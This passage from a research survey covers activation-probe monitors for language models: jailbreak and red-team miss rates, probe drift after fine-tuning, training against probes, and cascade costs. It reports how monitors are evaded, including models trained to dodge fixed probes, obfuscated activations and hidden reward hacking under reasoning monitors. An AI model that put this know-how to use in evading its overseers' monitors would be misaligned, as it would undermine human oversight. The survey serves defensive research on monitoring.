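Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes on two sets of disguised requests. They made the first by applying published jailbreaks to the short attack prompts, and the second, the red-team set, by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack prompt once. Rewriting could make a request harmless, so they had a language model check that the response to the rewritten request was at least as harmful as the response a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original prompt.

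| Probe | Published jailbreaks missed | Red-team prompts missed | Short coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 70.48% | 47.56% | 1.05% | 11.41% |
| Attention | 2.40% | 43.39% | 0.3% | 10.07% |
| Attention within rolling windows (the selected probe) | 2.41% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 6.71% |
| MultiMax, default number of heads | 5.17% | 44.78% | 0.3% | 4.70% |
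| Trained with rolling windows, used with MultiMax | 3.58% | 22.97% | 0.5% | 12.75% |
| Linear, trained with a mean, used with exponential smoothing | 2.95% | 14.15% | 1.01% | 16.78% |
| Trained with attention, used with a maximum | 0.8% | 3.94% | 1.88% | 17.45% |

The mean probe missed 70% of the published jailbreaks, while the attention probe missed only 2%. The first four probes in the table each missed between 42% and 48% of the red-team prompts. A developer who had tested only published jailbreaks would have concluded that the attention probe was nearly secure.

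The pooling rules that helped the probes on long prompts made little difference on the red-team prompts. The selected probe and MultiMax had caught nearly all the long attacks, while the mean and attention probes had missed most of them. On the 431 red-team prompts, the best and worst of these four probes differed by only 22 misses. Dilution by a long text can't explain these failures, since the red-team prompts came from short requests. The rewriting may have changed how the model represented the request, so that even the most suspicious tokens scored low, but Kramár and colleagues did not test this.

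The bottom three rows show that some changes to the pooling rule did help. The probe trained with attention and used with a maximum missed only 3.94% of the red-team prompts, but it also flagged 17% of harmless security questions and 70% of harmless multi-message conversations about security. The smoothed probe flagged 75% of those conversations. The probe trained with rolling windows and used with MultiMax missed about half as many red-team prompts as the selected probe and flagged slightly fewer short coding prompts, but it flagged nearly twice as many harmless security questions. Kramár and colleagues did not select it because its overall error was also more uncertain.

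Whether the four miss rates are similar also depends on the threshold. When the researchers gave misses less weight, the attention probe missed 47.56% of the red-team prompts, the selected probe 69.61%, MultiMax 71.93% and the mean probe 83.06%. Each then flagged between 0.06% and 0.21% of short coding prompts. The attention probe had missed seven out of eight long attacks, but it was clearly the best of the four on short disguised ones.

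Besides changing the threshold, the new weights may have favoured a different one of the 100 training runs for each design. Under the new weights, the attention probe both missed slightly fewer published jailbreaks and flagged fewer harmless prompts, which raising the threshold alone could not achieve.

The red-team set that Kramár and colleagues call adaptive is closer to a recorded one, because the final version gave the attacking model only one attempt per request. An earlier version allowed up to ten attempts and told the model after each one whether the monitor had caught it. The model succeeded less often with this feedback than the formula above predicts for independent repetitions of the first attempt, with $q$ set to the first attempt's success rate, so the researchers dropped the repeated attempts. Better instructions for the attacking model raised the success rate of a single attempt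 from 20% to 26%, so a more determined attacker would probably do better still. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Separate language models that read the text also missed some of the red-team prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.87%.

All of Google's probes read every token of the prompt at a single layer, so the results compare ways of pooling the same activations. They don't show whether a probe that read only the last token would have done worse, or whether one that read every layer would have done better.

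### Attacks on the activations themselves

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that attackers could alter activations so that many kinds of monitor failed, but doing this without reducing the model's performance was harder when many layers were monitored at once. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) takes the attacks' success as evidence that examining thousands of numbers does not by itself make a monitor secure.

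Models can also learn to evade monitors. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that models trained against their monitors evaded those that pooled with a mean or median, while those that used attention or a maximum remained effective. All of these monitors drew on many tokens, but the effective ones could give most of the weight to a few. In that experiment, giving every token equal influence made a monitor easier to evade.

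## What does further training do to the signal a monitor relies on?

A monitor can stop working without any attack because developers keep changing the model it reads. They train the model on new examples, compress it to make it cheaper to run, or replace it with a new model built from it. Researchers call a probe frozen if it isn't updated when the model changes, and stale once those changes have made it unreliable.

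When a frozen probe becomes less accurate after further training, the model may now encode the evidence along a different direction, the evidence may be readable at other tokens or layers instead, or it may have disappeared.

### Testing with a new probe

A developer can often tell these cases apart by training a new probe on the updated model, using the same labelled examples and the same position. If the new probe works where the frozen one fails, the signal has survived and the old probe was reading it wrongly. If the new probe fails too, the next step is to try other positions.

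| Frozen probe | New probe, same position | New probes, other positions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | – | The signal has changed little along the old direction |
| Fails | Works | – | The model encodes the signal differently |
| Fails | Fails | At least one works | The signal is now readable elsewhere |
| Fails | Fails | All fail | The signal is gone, or these probes cannot read its new form |

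The last row is the least certain, since another probe might still succeed.

A change in encoding, known as representation drift, can affect a linear probe in two ways. Suppose the update turns each activation $x$ into $Ax + t$, where the matrix $A$ rotates or stretches the activations and the vector $t$ moves them all by the same amount. The frozen probe's score becomes

$$w \cdot (Ax + t) + b = (A^{\top}w)\cdot x + (b + w \cdot t)$$

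The matrix changes the direction that the probe effectively measures, which can mix up harmful and harmless texts. The vector only adds a constant, $w \cdot t$, to every score. If harmful texts scored about 2, harmless ones about −2 and the threshold was 0, a constant of −3 would bring the scores to about −1 and −5. The monitor would then flag almost nothing, although its AUROC would stay the same because the ranking is unchanged. Resetting the threshold would fix this error, but not a large change in direction.

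*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* gives a formula for how much a turn should matter. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres $d$ widths apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest case, with the two groups forming equally round clouds, turning the signal by an angle $\theta$ reduces the separation that the frozen probe measures to $d\cos\theta$. A probe that began with an AUROC of 0.90 would fall to about 0.85 after a turn of 35°, 0.74 after 60° and 0.50 after 90°.

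### Which updates make probes stale?

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the broadest test of frozen probes. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Each probe read only the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers.

Duan then applied twelve updates. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory. The other seven were forms of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. All seven used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Three kept the added weights separate, three merged them into the model, and one, QLoRA, trained them on top of a quantized model. The fine-tuning taught the models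 to follow general instructions, to refuse unsafe requests or to remove personal information from text.

Each case in the table is one combination of model, subject, update, layer and random sample of training data. The total is 2,520 because some types of quantization were available for only one model.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
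|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantization did little damage, probably because it is designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is not. Merging the added weights or keeping them separate made almost no difference, even to which probes failed, so the training itself caused the failures, not the way the developer ran the model afterwards.

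The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail of the text, which training can displace more easily than a broad theme. Some of the fine-tuning also directly changed how the models handled such information. But the probes for requests to refuse stayed accurate even though some of the fine-tuning was about refusal.

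A small fall in AUROC could hide a larger loss in practice. For high-stakes situations, the median fall was only 0.014, but the median detection rate at a 1% false positive rate dropped by 11.7 percentage points.

The large number of cases makes these percentages look more precise than they are. Many cases share a model, a subject and an update, and there were only two models, so the results could be quite different on a third.

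### Most of the lost accuracy was recoverable

In 42 of the cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated models and measured how much of the loss they recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{frozen}}}{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{frozen}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{before}}$ is the AUROC before the update, and $A_{\text{frozen}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are the AUROCs of the frozen and new probes after it. The median recovery was 0.981. If a frozen probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.80, a new probe with that recovery would reach about 0.947. The signal had therefore usually survived at the same position, but the frozen probe was measuring the wrong direction.

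Duan found a way to repair a probe without the labelled examples needed to train a new one. The developer runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, then fits a linear map that approximates the old activations from the new ones. The frozen probe then reads the mapped activations. Duan tested this realignment on 216 cases. No repair was needed in 105 of them, and the realignment repaired the other 111.

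On average, realignment returned the probes for both personal information and harmful requests to about their original AUROC. The probes for personal information had lost between 0.13 and 0.15 and recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. These results were much better than the lenient standard for a repair, which was recovering half the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70. When Duan deliberately mismatched the pairs of activations, the map made the probes much worse, so the improvement did not come simply from adding another fitted step.

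### Why did larger changes do less damage?

Distillation, which trains a model on text written by a stronger one, is a heavier intervention than a small LoRA update. Yet *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found almost no loss in AUROC after distillation. The study trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two models trained from each, a reasoning model distilled on about 800,000 examples and an ordinary chat model. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on new prompts of the kind used to train the probes, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

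The turns of 17° to 35° were too small to do much harm, and they did less than the formula predicts. After distillation, the formula predicts that the frozen probes would keep 82% to 86% of the separation a new probe could achieve, but they kept 88% to 98%. Part of the turn may have been in directions the probe does not measure. The successors were also slightly easier to read than the base models, which offset some of the loss.

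Directions unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* measured 38 of them, including one based on whether a prompt began with "How". Distillation therefore seems to have moved the models' representations in general, not just the signal for harm.

Although AUROC held steady, the probes produced more false positives on the distilled models. With the threshold unchanged, they flagged between 38% and 68% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts, up from between 29% and 42% on the base models.

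Differences in design may explain why Duan's probes degraded more. The distillation study averaged the last eight tokens of each prompt and chose the layer that worked best on the training prompts. Duan read only the last token and included layers that a developer might never choose. Duan also put the prompts in chat format, so the last token came just before the model's reply. Fine-tuning that changes how a model replies might alter the activation there more than elsewhere, although neither study tested this. The results are closer for harmful requests, which both studies covered. Duan's probes for these had a median fall of 0.024 across all updates, much less than for personal information.

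### Probes that failed completely

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports much faster decay. In experiments on small models, frozen probes fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 steps of continued training, for all three random seeds tested. The activations still contained the information the probes needed, since a map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of unlabelled activations restored the probes' original performance.

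Dingeto also tested which kind of map was needed. Rotation alone recovered about half of the loss, and a map that could also stretch or skew the activations, in 16 to 64 dimensions, was needed to recover nearly all of it. The angle between an old and a new direction is therefore an incomplete measure of drift, which may be another reason it predicted so little in the distillation study.

The 1,500 steps are a poor guide to how long a probe would last in a large model. A small model can change much more in that many steps than a large one adapted with LoRA, and the number of steps does not measure how far the weights have moved. But the result shows that a probe can be at chance level while the signal is fully intact.

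### Reading relationships instead of coordinates

Another way to handle drift is to give the probe something that changes less than the activations do. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by how much its activations resemble those of a fixed set of reference texts, or anchors. If $g(x)$ joins the activations from every layer into one vector, the probe reads the angles

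$$r_i(x) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th anchor. Most of the experiments used 300 anchors, and the safety experiments used 600. If training rotates all the activations together, the angles between them stay the same, and so do the probe's scores. Moving all the activations by a constant vector can still change the angles.

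The representation has the same number of entries for every model, so a developer can move a probe to a model with a different number of layers, or even to one that another company trained separately. Bakker and Louizos compared each transferred probe with an anchored probe trained on the target model itself, and measured how much of the latter's AUROC above chance (0.5) the transferred probe kept. On average, transferred probes kept 85% for safety monitoring, 88% for predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct, and 91% for predicting the correct answers to trivia questions. Ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between two separately trained models of the same size.

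Some transfers failed. When Bakker and Louizos applied their mathematics probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model not included in these averages, the AUROC was between 52.4% and 53.1%. New probes trained on that model reached between 78.5% and 78.7%, so the information was readable, but not with the rule learned from the other models. The losses were also larger when measured by detection rate at a 10% false positive rate instead of AUROC.

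Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's test, fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models on refusal data. Anchored probes that used every layer held up better than both ordinary probes and anchored probes that used a single layer. Their advantage over the single-layer anchored probes suggests that using more layers made the monitor more stable, in addition to any benefit from the anchors. The test covered only one family of models and one subject.

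### Signals that training removes

Dingeto's experiments include two cases in which new probes also failed. In one, an added training objective pulled a model's activations towards imperfect reconstructions of themselves, which removed details that the reconstructions lacked. Probes trained afterwards could no longer read those details properly, so realignment could not restore them. The model still predicted text as well as before, so a developer who checked only its general performance would not have noticed the loss.

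In the other case, Dingeto first trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, with an extra term in the training objective. The term rewarded activations from which a linear probe could detect which of 64 common words had appeared in the recent text. New probes then had an AUROC of about 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in a model trained without the term.

Dingeto then continued training without the extra term and fitted new probes at each checkpoint. Their AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.85 after 250 steps and to about 0.80 after 2,000, close to the level of the other model. Because the probes were new each time, drift cannot explain the decline. Using the extra term on every tenth step kept the AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90.

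The model seems to have made little use of the added signal, since replacing the activations at the position that held it hardly changed the model's behaviour. Ordinary training therefore created no pressure to preserve the signal, even though the probes initially had an excellent AUROC.

### Signals that training creates

Further training can also produce evidence that was missing before. He et al. rewrote harmful and harmless exchanges in five encodings that Llama-3.1-8B could not read. On these, their probe, trained on plain text, had an AUROC of about 60%, near chance. They then trained a small set of added weights so that the model could read the encodings. Without retraining, the same probe reached an AUROC of up to 98.85%, close to its 99.90% on plain text.

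Before this training, the model could not interpret the text, so its activations contained little evidence of harm. The problem was not that the monitor read the wrong tokens or layers. Once the model could interpret the text, it represented the harmful meaning much as it did for plain text. This is reassuring for developers, because a model that cannot interpret a harmful request is also unlikely to answer it usefully.

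The probe also kept working after the fine-tuning itself, which often made Duan's probes stale. The probe from He and colleagues reads every layer and every token, while Duan's read one layer and one token. That difference may have helped, but the studies also used different training data and different kinds of probes. The encoding experiment did not train the model to avoid detection. Its results are also AUROCs, which do not show how many harmful exchanges the probe would catch at a low false positive rate.

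### Penalizing what a monitor detects

In all these cases, any harm to the monitor was a side effect. A developer can also use the monitor in training by penalizing the model whenever the monitor detects misconduct. This is meant to stop the misconduct, but the model can also lower the penalty by misbehaving in ways the monitor does not detect.

As Dingeto notes, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning led to hidden reward hacking instead of honesty. Because that monitor read text, the result does not show what the same kind of training would do to an activation monitor.

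*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, tested the idea on activations. It used two models that readily answered harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its usual refusals, and a third model, Qwen3-14B, that often gave dishonest answers under pressure. At each step, the model wrote its own replies, a probe scored every token, and training changed the model to lower the scores. With one probe, the quantity that training minimized was

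$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(0,\,1+s_t) + \beta\,\text{KL}$$

Here $s_t$ is the probe's score at token $t$, and positive scores indicate misconduct. A token adds nothing to the first term once its score is −1 or lower, so the model gains nothing by lowering it further.

The second term discourages other changes in behaviour. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's predictions for the next token, $p$, have moved from the original model's predictions, $p_0$:

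$$\text{KL} = \sum_{y} p_0(y)\,\ln\frac{p_0(y)}{p(y)}$$

The sum covers every possible next token $y$. The divergence is zero if the two models' predictions are identical. If the original model gave two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new one gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. The weight $\beta$ was 4 or 16, depending on the model. The researchers calculated this term only on harmless exchanges, to preserve the model's ordinary abilities but not its harmful answers.

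### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

The study compared three ways of handling the probe. A frozen probe stays the same throughout. After each step, an updated probe continues training from its current weights on the model's new activations, while a retrained probe starts again from scratch.

Training against a frozen probe failed. The first term of the objective fell to zero, so the probe no longer flagged anything, but the model kept giving harmful answers, whose harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless replies had both moved in the same direction until even the harmful ones were on the safe side of the probe's fixed threshold. The two groups remained separate, so this was mostly the constant shift described earlier, which a new threshold could correct. *RL-Obfuscation* also found that models could learn to evade a fixed monitor,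 depending on how the monitor pooled its scores.

Harmful answers became much less common when the researchers updated the probe, and retraining from scratch gave similar results. This is probably because shifting all the activations together no longer helps when the threshold moves with them. The researchers updated the probe on a fixed set of labelled replies, so it kept learning to distinguish harmful from harmless text. The model could then lower its penalty by writing text that the probe recognised as harmless.

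That text was often not what a developer would want. A penalty based on a probe discourages some replies but does not specify a good one. In the versions selected for low harmfulness and preserved abilities, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. More often they changed the subject, gave an answer with no usable content or produced garbled text. Garbled text made up a large share of Mistral's replies. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish".

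The results for honesty were better. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. Its replies stayed coherent, and it often corrected the false claim in the question.

### Could new probes still detect the misconduct?

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes and took the best result from any layer. For harmful text, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. This range includes the models trained against frozen probes, which had learned to evade those probes but not new ones. For dishonesty, the new probes reached 0.98 to 0.99 in the models trained against updated probes, compared with 0.99 before training.

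But the signal had changed form. By the end of training, the updated and retrained probes had turned by up to about 90° from their starting direction. In the models trained against retrained probes, some later layers also became harder to read, though the best layer still worked nearly as well as before. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a signal that fades at some positions and remains readable at others. A monitor that read only one of those later layers would have lost accuracy even with a new probe, while one that also read earlier layers could have kept most of its accuracy.

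The main tests of detectability used replies from existing datasets. They show that the trained models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text, but not that a probe would catch the models' own remaining misconduct. The study also reports AUROCs instead of detection rates at a low false positive rate. On the pressure test for honesty, new probes trained on other examples were already weak before the further training, with an AUROC of 0.73, and scored 0.69 to 0.72 after it.

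The training was also short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. The researchers leave open whether stronger or longer training would teach a model to hide the signal from new probes as well. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, December 2025) found that a model trained directly for evasion can learn to evade activation monitors that were not used in its training.

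## What does wider coverage cost, and which designs make it affordable?

A monitor that reads more tokens and layers has more evidence, but it also reads more harmless text that can cause false alarms. The extra reading takes very little compute once the monitor is running, but training a monitor on long texts takes much more.

### False alarms in long texts

With a maximum rule and independent tokens, a false alarm rate of 1% at 1,000 tokens becomes 63% at 100,000. To bring it back to 1%, the developer would have to raise the threshold until the chance of a false alarm per token fell from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10 million, and the monitor would then miss more harmful passages.

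Real tokens are not independent, because attention mixes information between them and a text usually stays on one subject. Suppose 1% of harmless texts are about chemistry and each of their tokens has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the rule, while other texts never trigger it. The average chance per token is still 1 in 100,000. But the rule now flags 0.63% of all texts when they are 1,000 tokens long and 1% when they are 100,000 tokens long, so the overall rate hardly depends on length. All the false alarms come from chemistry texts, and long chemistry texts nearly always cause one.

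Google's tests show that the independent-token formula predicts false alarm rates poorly. MultiMax flagged 0.3% of short coding prompts and 7.76% of harmless prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. If the short prompts averaged 10,000 tokens, which is probably an overestimate, each long prompt would be equivalent to 90 short ones, and the formula would predict a rate of 24%. The version with 20 heads flagged 1.12% of short prompts and 82% of long ones, for which the formula would predict 64%. Because the formula overestimates the rate for one probe and underestimates it for the other, developers have to measure false alarms on long harmless texts directly.

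### Reading everything is cheap

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that an all-layer probe uses 377,000 operations per token. It does one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. The model it monitors has 27 billion parameters and needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds less than 0.001%. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would add 15%. Reading one layer instead of 46 would remove only about 369,000 operations per token, so the compute needed to run a probe is no reason to leave layers out.

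Reading every token is also cheap. An attention probe might seem to need all the earlier tokens again whenever a new one arrives, because its weights must always add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that it can update its score step by step. In the notation used earlier for attention probes, the system keeps two running totals:

$$N_t = N_{t-1} + e^{q\cdot x_t}\,(v\cdot x_t), \qquad D_t = D_{t-1} + e^{q\cdot x_t}, \qquad S_t = \frac{N_t}{D_t}$$

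The work per token stays the same however long the text becomes, because the query vector $q$ is the same for every token.

A probe can combine its readings in more elaborate ways and still be much smaller than a language model. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) built probes that read every token at every layer. Each probe combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combines these vectors into a single vector for classification. The paper compares three ways of combining: a plain mean or maximum, a weighted average with learned weights, and self-attention, which updates each token's vector using all the others before pooling. The table gives F1 scores on two collections of harmful and harmless prompts, with Llama-3.2-3B as the monitored model. WildGuard is a separate language model trained to detect harmful text, and MULI is a classifier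 that reads only the monitored model's predictions for the first token of its reply.

| Method | Trained parameters | ToxicChat | ToxicChat, after training on WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or maximum | 3,000 | 73.5 | 53.3 | 82.8 |
| Learned weights | 100,000 | 80.5 | 64.8 | 86.0 |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 | 88.6 |
| MULI | 130,000 | 77.8 | – | 83.8 |
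| WildGuard | 7 billion | – | 70.8 | 88.9 |

The self-attention probe roughly matched WildGuard with 0.5% as many parameters. But the simplest probe, which also read every token and layer, did worse than MULI on both collections. Wide coverage did not help when the probe combined the readings crudely.

The two better designs may not suit very long prompts. The design with learned weights computes them from scores limited to between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another. In a 1,000-token text, a single token can therefore get at most about 0.7% of the total weight, and the rest of the text easily dilutes a short harmful passage. Self-attention can pick out such a passage more sharply, but it compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons.

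### Training on long texts is expensive

A running monitor can discard each activation after reading it. Training a monitor uses the same activations many times, so the developer must either store them or rerun the language model to recompute them.

At two bytes per number, an activation with 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes. Storing one activation per token for a million-token prompt takes about 8 gigabytes for one layer and 377 gigabytes for 46 layers. A thousand such prompts would take about 8 terabytes for one layer and 377 terabytes for all 46 layers.

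Kramár and colleagues use a single layer and recommend storing its activations on disk, which lets them try many designs without running Gemini each time. Cunningham and colleagues use every layer and recommend computing the activations during training instead. Kramár and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of layers, since storage and loading time grow in proportion to it.

Long prompts make a monitor harder to train even when it reads only one layer. Kramár and colleagues normally load all the training activations into the processors' memory once and use every example at each step. They could not do this with long prompts, so training on them cost 22 times as much, even after improvements to the loading system made the processors about five times as productive.

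All-layer probes have so far been tested on easier, shorter inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cut off their test exchanges at 20,000 tokens, so their results provide little evidence about performance on prompts fifty times longer. They also found that training on more than about a quarter of their exchanges did not improve the probe, which reduces the training data needed.

A developer can avoid most of the training cost with a design that learns from short prompts but still works on long ones, such as the rolling-window probe that Kramár and colleagues selected. They also searched for such designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that missed 4.76% of the long attacks and flagged 1.72% of the long harmless prompts. Its weighted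 error across all the tests was 2.53%, close to the 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts. However, the search also used some long prompts to score the candidates.

### Requiring evidence that lasts

He and colleagues' top-K rule averages the eight highest-scoring windows, which is meant to prevent false alarms from a few alarming words. Because the windows overlap, all eight can come from a single passage of 23 tokens, so the rule favours sustained evidence but does not require it to appear in several separate passages.

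The variance penalty discourages isolated peaks in harmless texts. If $\bar{s}_t$ is the average score of the window ending at token $t$, the penalty is

$$V = \frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar{s}_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar{s}_t/2}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the window scores, weighted by $p_t$. Windows with higher scores get more weight, so a text with a few high peaks has a large penalty, while one with uniform scores has none. The training objective adds 0.01 times the penalty for each harmless example.

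To measure how much each part contributes, He and colleagues started from the training method of Cunningham and colleagues, which gives the most weight to the highest-scoring windows. They report log-space AUROC, which in effect averages the detection rate over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, weighting the ranges 0.1–1% and 1–10% equally. Random scoring would get about 2%.

| Training method | Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | Biology, Qwen3-8B | Biology, Gemma-2-9B | Chemistry, Llama-3.1-8B | Chemistry, Qwen3-8B | Chemistry, Gemma-2-9B |
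|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted windows | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| The same, with the penalty | 69.0 | 63.2 | 72.8 | 79.3 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Top 8 windows | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| The same, with the penalty | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

In biology, most of the improvement came from the top-8 rule, and the penalty added 2 to 3 points. The gains in chemistry were much smaller, and for Llama they were no larger than the variation between training runs. Both methods use exponential smoothing once the monitor is running, so the improvement comes from what the probe learned. Eight windows worked better than four or sixteen.

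He and colleagues report that detection at a 1% false positive rate improved by 35.55% over strong baselines. This could be a relative increase, which would raise a detection rate of 50% to 68%, or an increase in percentage points, which would raise it to about 86%. They also report a 16.80% improvement in log-space AUROC, which is certainly in points because it is the difference between 82.15 and 65.35.

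Scores depended heavily on the harmless texts used for testing. On a biology test that compared attacks with ordinary chats, the full method raised Qwen3's score from 86.7 to 94.1. On another test, where the harmful and harmless conversations were all about biology, the published averages imply a rise from about 35 to 67. Testing against ordinary chats made the older probe look much better than it was at telling harmful biology from harmless biology.

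The method still causes false alarms when a whole conversation is about an alarming subject. In one example, a user asked for advice on a video game where the player spreads a disease, and most of the probes classified the conversation as harmful. Requiring lasting evidence does not help, because the harmless conversation also scores highly for a long time.

The method can also miss brief evidence. Suppose again that harmful tokens score +5, all others score −1 and the threshold is 0. A maximum rule flags a text with one harmful token. The top-8 rule needs three in a row, and the smoothing that He and colleagues apply to the windows raises this to four. A full sentence of instructions would easily exceed the threshold, but a single telling word would not, nor would several words scattered through a long text.

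The method lost much of its advantage on texts of about 300 tokens, which were far shorter than the texts of about 3,000 tokens in the biology and chemistry tests. For high-stakes conversations of this shorter length, its average score with Llama was 66.5, compared with 65.9 for softmax-weighted windows and 69.7 for an attention probe. He et al. suggest that short texts contain less sustained evidence and that "high-stakes" was defined more loosely, so these results do not isolate the effect of length.

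Developers can also improve a probe without adding compute at run time by changing which activations it reads. He et al. compared probes on the residual stream with probes on the attention or feed-forward outputs at the same tokens and layers. In chemistry, reading the feed-forward outputs raised log-space AUROC by 6.6 to 12 points. A developer who reads the whole residual stream may therefore gain more by changing what the probe reads at each position than by adding positions.

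### Passing suspicious cases to a second monitor

A cascade uses a cheap monitor on everything and a more accurate one only on the cases that the first passes on, or escalates. If the first monitor costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first escalates a share $f$ of exchanges, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f c_2$$

Anthropic's first cascade used two language models. The smaller one needed about a third as much compute as the larger and escalated about 10% of traffic to it, so the cascade used about 0.43 times as much compute as running the larger model on everything. The production system replaced the smaller model with an all-layer probe, which needs almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic. This lowered the total to about 0.055 times, a nearly eightfold reduction that agrees with the one Cunningham and colleagues report.

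| Anthropic system | Relative computing cost | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cascades produced only part of the reduction in compute. A newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier cut compute by a factor of three on its own. The production system also refused slightly more requests than the two systems before it.

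The production system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe escalates an exchange, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scores it too, and the system combines the two scores:

$$S = 0.55\,S_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,S_{\text{classifier}}$$

In the December 2025 trial on real traffic, fewer than one in a hundred escalations would have led to a refusal, which is why the developer can tolerate a low threshold for the probe. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover.

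Kramár and colleagues tested a different kind of cascade, with two thresholds. The system uses the probe's classification if the score is very low or very high and sends the prompt to Gemini only if the score falls in between. The best version had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. They report the share of prompts sent to Gemini as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The cost saving is much clearer than the improvement in accuracy, which is uncertain because the error bars overlap and they chose the best version using the test data.

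The second monitor checks only what the probe escalates, so the whole system misses any attack the probe misses. If a probe escalates 90% of attacks and the second monitor catches 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%.

### Why it helps when monitors make different mistakes

An ensemble combines the scores of several monitors. Suppose two monitors' scores have random errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between the errors is $r$. The variance of the error in their average is

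$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+r)}{2}$$

Averaging two monitors' scores doesn't help if their errors are identical, but it halves the variance if the errors are unrelated, because one monitor's overestimate often offsets the other's underestimate.

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with two language-model classifiers of different sizes on recorded attacks. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's were. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also missed fewer attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe used far less compute than either. This is probably because the probe reads the protected model's activations while the classifiers read the text. The researchers chose the weights for combining scores on the same attacks they used for testing, which may have made the result look slightly better than it was,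 but equal weights worked almost as well.

The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, which is another reason to check its result with a second monitor before refusing a request.

### When a second probe adds little

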